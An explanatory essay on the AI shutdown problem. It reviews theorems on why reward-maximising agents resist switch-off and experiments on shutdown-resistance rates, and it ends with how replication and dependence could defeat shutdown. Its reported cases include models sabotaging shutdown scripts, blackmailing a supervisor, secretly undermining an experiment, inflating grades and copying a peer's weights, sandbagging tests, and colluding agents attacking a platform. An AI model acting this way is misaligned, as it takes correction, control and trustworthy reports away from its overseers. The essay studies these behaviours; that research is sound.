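*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the negative results to a broad class of agents that maximise their expected reward. In the paper's model, the agent has an off action that gives it zero reward from then on, but it can also tamper with its reward to receive a large fixed amount instead. Tampering is always worth more than zero, so the agent never chooses to switch off. No amount of harm to people changes this, because harm affects the agent's choice only through the reward.

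In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The first of three theorems is about an agent that can press the button, leave it alone, or make it less likely that anyone will press it. The agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and doesn't care about the button itself, only about what happens afterwards. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects when nobody presses the button, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

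The agent will therefore leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way. Thornley's other two theorems suggest that this is rare in a competent agent that can rank all its options. They also suggest that such an agent will give up something to get the outcome it prefers, and that a more patient agent will give up more. This is awkward for developers, because an agent's usefulness on long projects depends largely on its patience.

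Thorstad objects to the assumption that the agent doesn't care about the button itself. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it wants to eat it, but it drops it when told to. The dog has a preference about what to do if someone asks, and an AI could have one too. An agent that cared about respecting people's requests would see an important difference between disabling the button before anyone had asked it to stop and disabling it afterwards.

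Thornley replies that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button in every situation it might meet. Thorstad answers that this matters only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who ask it to stop. Both points seem right. The theorem shows that a competent agent won't accept shutdown unless something in its preferences makes it do so, and Thorstad shows that ordinary respect for other people's wishes might be enough. We need experiments to find out how reliably training can produce that respect.

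### Leaving some preferences out

Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that an agent can rank all its options. An agent that can't rank some of them has what philosophers call incomplete preferences. This differs from indifference, because a small improvement to one option usually won't settle the choice. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-pound notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny, but someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician usually won't be swayed by an extra hundred pounds a year for lawyers.

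Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes that last equally long. It would prefer finishing two jobs in an hour to finishing one, but would have no preference between working for an hour and working for a day, however much it could do in a day. A small benefit from dismantling the shutdown button would then no longer lead the agent to dismantle it, because the benefit would come with a longer life, and the agent has no preference between lives of different lengths.

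Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried this out in 2026 with simple agents that collect coins on a grid, as Thorstad recounts. By moving onto a certain square, an agent could make the game last longer. The researchers rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for not favouring short or long games. They measured the second of these with a score for neutrality:

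Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*)

where P(*l*) is the probability that the agent's game has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1. One that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible results on both measures.

The method makes agents less useful, a loss Thorstad calls a safety tax. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent would choose the long game and get 100. A neutral agent would choose at random and average 50.5, and it would still choose at random if the long game offered a million. The size of the tax would depend on who controls how long the agent runs. If people decide that, the agent's neutrality makes little difference. The tax would be large for a robot on a distant planet that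 had to keep its own battery charged but had no preference about whether it ran out.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the off-switch game. The machine it describes is uncertain what people want, and its preferences about shutdown are independent of its other preferences. No one has shown that either idea works in a large language model that carries out long projects, which is a very different setting from a grid with a few coins. But these results do answer the practical question LeCun's safeguards raised, at least on paper, by showing that an agent can be competent without having a reason to resist shutdown, if its designers can choose its preferences.

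### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Designers of neural networks can't directly choose a network's preferences, so it would help to know how many possible goals would give an agent reason to stay on. Turner and colleagues set out to count these goals. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and a reward function gives each state a score. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy would earn more reward.

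Suppose an agent can either switch off for good or stay on and settle in one of three other states, and that it cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different scores to these four states, and the off state gets the highest score in 6 of them. In the other 18, the best policy is to stay on. With 999 other states instead of three, switching off would be best for one assignment in a thousand.

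The theorems make this precise for much more complicated environments, using symmetries between the states an agent can reach. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can end up in thousands of others. For most reward functions, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward should therefore avoid dying immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring rules.

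Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an agent could achieve from that state across a wide range of goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only that state's reward. A state where the agent can choose between staying permanently and moving permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. Survival counts as seeking power in this sense because it keeps more choices open.

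The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally, that its world has a finite number of states, and that it can observe its situation fully. They give every reward function equal weight, although developers don't choose reward functions at random. They also don't show that the agent would harm anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

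*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, relaxed some of these assumptions. They point out that trained agents may be far from optimal, and they found that an agent need only be retargetable, meaning that changing its reward function, or a similar setting, can direct it towards different outcomes. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the approach to goals that an agent learns in training. According to Thorstad, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have led to the best behaviour in training. Many such goals differ only in unfamiliar situations, and if an unfamiliar situation offers many alternatives to shutdown, most of these goals are better served by staying on.

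Thorstad thinks this assumption is plainly false of today's models. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't consider stealing an albino snake just because they have never seen one. Similarly, training affects a model's behaviour in situations it didn't include, which is why models are useful at all.

In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) tests the counting method by replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it does nothing except count sheep. By the logic of the theorems, most goals would favour going to Dreamland, because it contains the most states. If that prediction is sound, the shutdown problem is easy to fix. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, then the number of states isn't much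 evidence about whether an agent would accept shutdown either.

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the original theorems, now warns against applying them to trained networks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes his argument that trained policies don't optimise reward. Reward shapes the network's weights, but that doesn't imply that the resulting network tries to get more of it. A theorem about policies that maximise a reward function therefore doesn't automatically apply to a network trained with that function.

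Turner also rejects the inference that what is true of most possible goals is probably true of a particular network's goal. The same kind of reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn anything. Among the functions that fit any set of training examples, vastly more fail on all other inputs than get them right. Yet trained networks often do get them right, because training doesn't pick functions at random.

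These are strong reasons not to infer a probability from the theorems, but they don't show that trained networks are safe. Turner still considers the later results informative about systems that choose actions for their consequences. He has also said that the criticism doesn't cover systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents, as AI companies have since been doing.

### How strong is the tendency?

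Some philosophers accept the tendency but think it is weaker than Bostrom supposed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. Gallow finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, and give it more options later. But these are biases, which could mean that an agent resists shutdown 51% or 99% of the time. They also do not lead straight to disaster. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

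*The Veto Variable* replies that an early shutdown makes an agent less likely to achieve any goal that requires it to keep running. An agent with random desires might have no such goal, and might even want to be off. But customers want agents for tasks such as writing a program or running a warehouse, which an agent can't do while it is off. Gallow's method therefore probably understates how often a commercial AI agent would have a reason to stay on, even if it is right about agents in general.

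In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raise a different difficulty, disputing Bostrom's claim that a rational agent would try to keep its goals unchanged. They argue that means-end rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to do anything its goals require. On this view, an agent could let its goals change without being irrational at any point.

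The timing problem does little to weaken the case about shutdown. The agent in the first example still has its task when it decides what to do about the switch, so there is no gap between the goal and the choice. Retraining planned by other people is similar. An agent that learns on Monday that its developers will change its goal on Tuesday still has the old goal on Monday, and can see that the change will make that goal harder to achieve. The timing problem is more convincing when an agent simply changes its mind.

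In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that the claim helps much with prediction. Without knowing what an agent wants, we often can't tell which of two options gives it more power. For instance, whether a seat in parliament or a billion dollars gives someone more power depends on what they plan to do with it.

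Shutdown looks like one of the easier cases, because an agent that is off has almost no options. Tarsney also finds that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Control over everything is useful for almost any goal, so the details of the goal matter less. If this is right, good behavior by weak agents doesn't provide much reassurance about very powerful ones.

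### Which agents would have a reason to resist?

An AI with a reason to resist shutdown might still not resist, because it might care more about something else, like the salesman who puts honesty before a sale. Resistance would also have to occur in the cases that matter most, where carrying on would lead to catastrophe. Thorstad points out that a catastrophe would wreck a great many goals, including any that involve people's welfare. But the agent might not expect a catastrophe. It could be sure that its plan was safe and that the operator had misunderstood it, like the confident robot in the last row of the off-switch table.

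Having a goal gives an agent a conditional tendency to resist shutdown. The tendency is strongest in an agent that pursues one fixed objective over a long period, is confident about what that objective is worth, and gives little weight to what people say about it. The arithmetic at the start of this section describes that agent's incentives almost completely, and greater intelligence would only help it find easier ways to interfere. An agent that wants to help people and knows it may have misunderstood them has a reason to protect its off switch, as long as it trusts their judgement more than its own on the matter. An agent with no preferences between longer and shorter lives would leave the switch alone because it wouldn't value the extra time, though so far such agents exist only in very simple settings.

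Today's language models don't fit neatly into any of these categories. They have absorbed a mixture of human values, instructions and habits, and we can't use the theorems to predict how a mixture will behave without knowing how strongly each part influences behavior. Developers can't yet determine this by examining a network. But they are training models to work alone on longer and longer projects and rewarding them for finishing, which would tend to strengthen whatever part of the mixture resembles the single-minded agent.

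## Do today's AI models resist being shut down?

Some AI models often resist shutdown in experiments, and others almost never do. The rate also depends heavily on the situation and the exact wording of the instructions, so no single figure describes AI models in general. Researchers disagree about why models resist, and their explanations lead to different predictions about more capable systems.

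### An unfinished list of maths problems

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen large language models. They asked each model to solve a list of simple maths problems, which it had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown, leaving the list unfinished. A trial counted as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown and carried on.

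The three most capable models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials, according to Thorstad. This isn't very surprising, since the researchers had asked them to finish a task and hadn't told them that accepting shutdown mattered more. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the message made clear that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

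Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising, and it is awkward for developers, who would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

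In earlier tests in 2025, the team warned some models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown. Every model that received this warning resisted more often. That looks like an aim to survive, but a model imitating machines in science fiction might react the same way. In the basic version of the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 never resisted, so the models from Grok's developer had not always behaved as Grok 4 did.

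### Survival or muddled instructions?

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested a less dramatic explanation, that the models couldn't tell whether solving the problems or accepting shutdown took priority. To test this, they built a similar test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times. They were stricter than Schlatter's team and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its work.

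| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Accepting shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model to make way for a newer one | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

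OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 trials each. A perfect record over 1,000 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, far below 93%. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, found the same pattern on a small scale. In that study, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 trials with instructions from Schlatter's team and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's.

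The last row of the table is the most informative. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after finishing its work as before, while one that resisted only to finish its work would have none, because a finished task makes *a* and *b* equal in the earlier inequality. All three models behaved like the second kind. Schlatter and colleagues had also connected the behaviour to incomplete tasks, so the two teams' views are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

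Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the resistance. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of trials after the team had told it to accept shutdown even if this interrupted the task, an instruction few people would find ambiguous. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the other team's clarified wording themselves and agreed that it worked less well than their own. This may be partly because their instructions also explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes stopped working altogether, apparently to accept shutdown, without taking the step that would let the shutdown go ahead.

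They concluded that such behaviour points to a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, more than to a model with its own agenda. A reader objected in the comments that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what one would expect from the subgoal argument. On this view, the clearer instructions outweighed the model's reason to resist without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful subgoal a capable agent might find. A reply distinguished a narrow tendency to prevent a shutdown that would interrupt the present task from a general tendency to preserve oneself whenever possible. The experiment is evidence only for the narrow tendency, but that is enough for the theory behind Hinton's warning, as long as there is usually some unfinished task.

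Thorstad gives four reasons not to draw strong conclusions from the study by Schlatter's team. First, continuing the maths problems would have harmed nobody, so the test doesn't show what a model would do if continuing caused a catastrophe. Second, it was a single study of a single task. Third, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance after the first instruction. Fourth, clearer instructions reduced or eliminated the resistance. The first and fourth reasons still hold, but later experiments have covered many more tasks and found resistance in other models.

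### Stopping an agent in the middle of its work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how seven recent models respond to a request to stop in the middle of a programming job. Elliott Thornley, whose theorems appeared in the previous section, is a co-author. The researchers took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a shutdown request, and had the model continue from there. They used 150 jobs, a third of them sessions with real software developers, and combined each with six kinds of request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

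An agent shouldn't obey every message that tells it to stop, because an attacker might have sent the message. The researchers gave the agents a way to confirm, using a digital signature, that the request came from their operator. With this check, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. At the other extreme, the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

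The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and some in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file the agent had to read. On Terminal-Bench 2, Biyani and colleagues found:

| Model | Ignored a real request, with a way to check it | Ignored a real request, with no way to check it | Obeyed a fake request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
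| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks very obedient in the middle column, but it would also stop for almost anyone. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't check and none of those it could, which looks more like caution about strangers than resistance to its operator. A test that only counts how often a model fails to stop would rank Gemini ahead of Fable 5, which is the wrong order for many purposes. The test would also have to track what models do, because most of the agents that failed to comply in the programming tests kept working without saying they refused.

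In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one request and then asked for a delay because it had finished the work but not submitted it. Another time, it received a warning about its computing budget along with an order to stop at once, but it treated the warning as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

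Of the six kinds of request, models in all three sets of jobs were most likely to comply with the one telling them that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use their changes. This is a further clue that they were resisting shutdown to finish the task, since cancelling it would remove their reason to continue. If they were mainly trying to stay on, the reason for the shutdown shouldn't matter much.

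Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation of these tests, which measure only what an agent does once a request arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score. The tests also cover only goals that people gave the agent for the job, so they wouldn't reveal how it would behave while pursuing a goal it had picked up in training.

### Blackmail

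In 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious form of resistance than refusing to stop. Its researchers let sixteen models from several companies send emails and read confidential information in invented workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model could work out from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, according to Fortune (2025).

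Claude Opus 4 was among the models that had never interfered with shutdown during the maths problems, so a clean record in one setting doesn't guarantee one in another. The high rates are also partly due to the scenario, which gave the model a threat, a secret and little else to work with. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in Claude's actual use.

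In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that the prompts in such experiments were largely responsible for models scheming or committing sabotage to preserve themselves (described in Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). The prompts had stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its original goal. When the researchers left that language out, the risk of this behavior dropped to almost nothing. They added that businesses almost never write such prompts.

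This is good news about most current uses of AI, but it isn't evidence against the subgoal argument. Telling a model that its goal matters above all makes it more like the single-minded agent that the theory predicts will resist shutdown. The finding suggests that today's models aren't single-minded by default, but that an ordinary user could make them so with an overemphatic prompt.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, argues that the safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of conversations and didn't cover situations in which the model could act through software tools. In its explanation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when the blackmail scenario put it in such a situation. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might be expected to.

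Two experiments support this. In a similar scenario, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character its safety training had shaped. And when the researchers trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave, along with stories about AIs acting well that didn't involve blackmail, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. If a fixed aim to survive had caused the blackmail, it is hard to see why this training would have reduced it so much.

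### Have newer models improved?

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail test, according to The Next Web (2026). Other models seem to have improved too. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports no blackmail in 24 runs of the same scenario, in a small experiment in June 2026. The models either refused or were refusing when they reached a length limit.

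A score of zero on this test does not show that a model will behave well in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained two models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios much like the test itself. In experiments, that kind of training lowered scores on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of audits. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The scenario is also famous, so newer models' training data may include descriptions of it.

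Teaching reasons worked better. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI avoiding the bad action cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about why the action was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers then got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised *people* facing ethical dilemmas. These conversations had little in common with the test, so the lesson is more likely to carry over to situations nobody has thought of, and this model did do better in the wider audits.

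*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of twelve models in a simulated AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The other eleven models interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs, though many intervened openly without permission. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario until they found them, so the rates don't tell us how often this would happen in real use. The agent's survival wasn't at stake, but an agent willing to overrule people secretly about an experiment might do the same about a shutdown.

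### Protecting other models

In spring 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses found that models also resist the shutdown of *other* models, a behavior they called peer preservation. According to Kahn, each of seven models had a job at a fictional company, either grading another AI's work or managing files that included that AI's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to prevent the shutdown, but it had access to company documents that described how the two had worked together.

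All seven models sometimes protected the other AI by inflating its grades, interfering with its shutdown or saving a copy of it. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the job openly, calling the shutdown "unethical". Gemini 3 Pro also interfered with its own shutdown more often when a peer was present, in 31% of trials compared with 1% when it was alone. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its own shutdown would make its peer "lose its partner".

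These results are hard to explain as an attempt to complete a task, because the models did their tasks badly in order to protect the other AI. Goal-emphasising prompts can't be the cause either, since Song said her team didn't use any. The researchers listed several possible explanations, including role-playing, patterns in human writing, safety training that had taught the models too broad an idea of harm, and, as Rogelberg reports, "something resembling AI solidarity".

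A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, suggests that the models seem to have been reluctant to hurt any colleague, rather than acting out of solidarity with other AIs. The effect appeared again in five models and was stronger towards peers with a good record, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The replicators then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade, and the models protected the human about as much as the AI. Companies increasingly use some AI models to check the work of others, and a model that protects a faulty system from shutdown could do as much damage as a system that protects itself.

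More capable models weren't consistently more or less likely to protect their peers. In one family of models, the larger ones tended to do so less often. Giving models more time to reason increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2.

### Arguing both sides of a replacement

Asking a model whether it wants to survive isn't much use, because developers train models to deny it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency instead. They showed a model the test scores of an AI system in use and a slightly better new one, and asked whether to switch. They asked once with the model in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. The scores were identical both times, so a model that judged only by the evidence would give the same answer twice. The self-preservation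 rate is the share of cases in which the model recommended keeping the old system when in the old system's role, but replacing it when in the new system's role.

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 the highest, at 77.7%. A model answering at random would score 25%, but it would also argue against its own role in another 25% of cases, which the models hardly ever did. When playing the old system, models brought up switching costs and risks that nobody had mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs as negligible when playing the new one.

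Much of this could be role-playing. A model told to play the current system, and then its proposed replacement, may argue differently in each role without either answer revealing a tendency to preserve itself. Migliarini and colleagues addressed this by having the models judge the same cases as outsiders. These verdicts usually agreed with the ones the models gave as the new system, but in the most biased models they had little relation to the ones given as the old system. So the distortion came mainly from the role that faced replacement. Self-preservation could explain this pattern, but so could training on many stories about people clinging to their jobs.

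The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better and there was a reasonable case for keeping the old one. But it persisted when the researchers described the old system as a known security risk. Describing the replacement as an updated version of the old system reduced the bias, from 33% to 17% in one model. That fits Bostrom's point that an agent has less reason to resist a successor that shares its goals, though people also mind being succeeded by their own children less than by a stranger. Instructing the same model to accept replacement reduced its bias to 3%, but a related model that didn't reason before answering stayed at 32% when given the instruction.

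More capable models didn't consistently have higher or lower rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 20%, while its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 61%. Longer reasoning usually reduced the bias, but that may be because it gave models time to notice they were being tested. A low rate doesn't always reflect good judgement. When given real test results instead of invented ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by worse models.

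### Incidents outside the experiments

Experiments like these show what models can do, not how often they do it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, makes the same distinction. Rogelberg reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of everyday AI use from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 cases in which the AI acted against the user's intentions or behaved deceptively. That is about 0.4%, and the category is much broader than resisting shutdown.

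The most serious incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test would score them, rather than survival.

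Bengio thinks the agents cooperated because of how developers train them. Agents that seek rewards and have overlapping goals do better if they communicate, so nobody has to teach them to conspire. Like Hinton, he thinks the problem could get worse as AI grows more capable, unless developers change the principles behind its training. The incident supports their general point that agents will break through restrictions to do well at a task, and an off switch is one such restriction.

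### What the explanations predict

Models' tendency to try to finish their tasks explains more of the evidence about their own shutdown than any other explanation. It accounts for why they always complied once the maths problems were finished, why they rarely resisted when a team cancelled the job, and why prompts that stressed the goal affected their behaviour. It is also the most worrying explanation, because it is a small-scale version of the subgoal argument. If it is right, resistance should increase as agents take on longer and more valuable projects. Clear instructions should continue to help, provided that developers train models to put those instructions first and that somebody has anticipated the situation.

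Confusion is a more hopeful explanation, because a model that resists after misunderstanding an instruction or suspecting that a shutdown request is fake should improve as it gets better at understanding people and checking facts. The very low rates of resistance in GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 are consistent with this. But confusion can't explain why some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and then kept working.

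If models are imitating fiction, their training matters more than their intelligence. Developers can fill each gap in the safety training as they find it, as Anthropic did, but every new power they give to AI agents may create another. Imitation could also explain the results that task completion can't, such as models protecting their colleagues and the old system inventing excuses, though an overcautious idea of harm would explain the protection of colleagues equally well.

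Awareness of being in a test could raise or lower a model's measured resistance. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro often considered whether getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. It did so in a third of its failures when it had no advance warning, and in 89% when it had been told to comply. Some of its resistance may therefore have been an attempt to give the researchers what they wanted. But in the role-swapping study, telling one model that it was in an evaluation cut its self-preservation rate from 33% to 20%. More capable models will presumably be better at recognising tests, so their measured rates could fall even if their behaviour in real use stayed the same. Biyani's team tried to reduce the problem by using real developers' sessions, which two other AI models found harder to identify as tests.

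A learned aim to survive has the least support. A model with that aim would resist shutdown even when it had no task left to finish and its instructions were clear, but in the experiment that came closest to those conditions, three models complied every time. Gemini 3 Pro's 1% rate when it was alone suggests the same. Models may still have a weak preference for survival, since resistance increased after the warning about never running again and some bias remained after an instruction to accept replacement. These results are fairly good evidence about today's models, because they aren't very good at hiding things. They would be much weaker evidence about a system that had such an aim and was clever enough to see that accepting every shutdown its developers staged was the surest way to stay in operation.

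## Could people switch off a superintelligent AI anyway?

An AI that tries to avoid shutdown may fail. A running model is a program on computers that people own. It needs a file containing its weights, many specialised chips, and electricity to power and cool them. Its operators can stop the program, disconnect it from the internet or cut the power without the AI's cooperation. So the third of the five claims, that some agents would succeed in resisting, needs its own argument.

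In his 2023 FAQ, Bengio responded to the claim that we can just unplug a dangerous AI with five obstacles taken from Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher. The AI might gain power too quickly, or without anyone noticing. It might have copies in many places, or be able to replicate itself. People might also depend on it too much to turn it off. Most of these could make shutdown difficult even if the AI did nothing to resist.

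### Noticing in time

As Wiener pointed out in 1961, people can't turn a machine off effectively unless they know that the danger point has come. If its power is growing quickly, they have little time to find out. If the number of copies of an AI doubles every *d* days and people take *t* days to react, there will be 2^(*t*/*d*) times as many copies by the time they do. The same delay can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on how fast the AI is copying itself. With a delay of 15 days, doubling once a month means about 40% more copies, while doubling every day means more than 32,000 times as many, though the AI would probably run out of chips before then.

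Bengio is most concerned about a sudden jump in intelligence. Someone might discover a better algorithm and run it on the enormous computing resources that companies already use for AI. Nobody would have to build a new data centre first, so outsiders might have no warning.

A slower gain in ability could also go unnoticed. Developers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Hastings-Woodhouse (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, warns that even well-designed tests might therefore miss an AI's ability to escape until it was too late. Tests can also miss an ability because nobody thought to look for it.

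### Finding every copy

Companies already run many copies of a model in several data centres, so that a fire or a power cut doesn't interrupt the service. A company with a record of every copy can still shut them all down without much difficulty. Shutdown is harder when some copies are unrecorded, perhaps because someone stole the weights or because the AI copied itself. If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they have about a 90% chance of finding every copy when there are 10, but only about a 5% chance when there are 300.

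Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommend that governments do more to protect model weights, which would help prevent unknown copies. It's too late to do this for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers can shut down only the copies running on their own servers.

Self-replication makes the task harder, because the copies that defenders miss can replace the ones they remove. As with an infectious disease, the outcome depends on the average number of new copies that each copy makes before defenders remove it. The population grows if that number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. At 0.8, for example, an outbreak of 1,000 copies will produce about 4,000 more before it dies out. So defenders don't have to find every copy at once, provided they can remove copies faster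 than new ones appear.

Bengio applies the same point to things an AI might release, such as a computer virus or a biological weapon. These could keep spreading after every copy of the AI was switched off, so the shutdown might come too late to prevent the harm.

### Would anyone want to press the button?

Switching off an AI that people rely on is expensive. Let *p* be the probability that the AI will do serious harm if it stays on, *L* the size of that harm, and *K* the cost of switching it off. If the shutdown is certain to work, it is worthwhile in terms of expected value when

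*p* × *L* > *K*

Suppose the harm from an AI would cost $100 billion. If switching the AI off costs $1 billion, doing so is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 1%. If hospitals, banks and power companies have come to rely on the AI, so that switching it off costs $40 billion, the threshold rises to 40%. People would then need much stronger evidence before they acted, and might get it too late.

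The company running the AI would have another reason to wait. If it expected to bear only a tenth of the harm but the whole $1 billion cost of a shutdown, its own threshold would be 10% instead of 1%. Bengio points out that companies also have an incentive to deploy their systems widely, which makes more people depend on them. Governments would have a similar problem with military AI, because switching it off could make them lose to a rival that left its own running.

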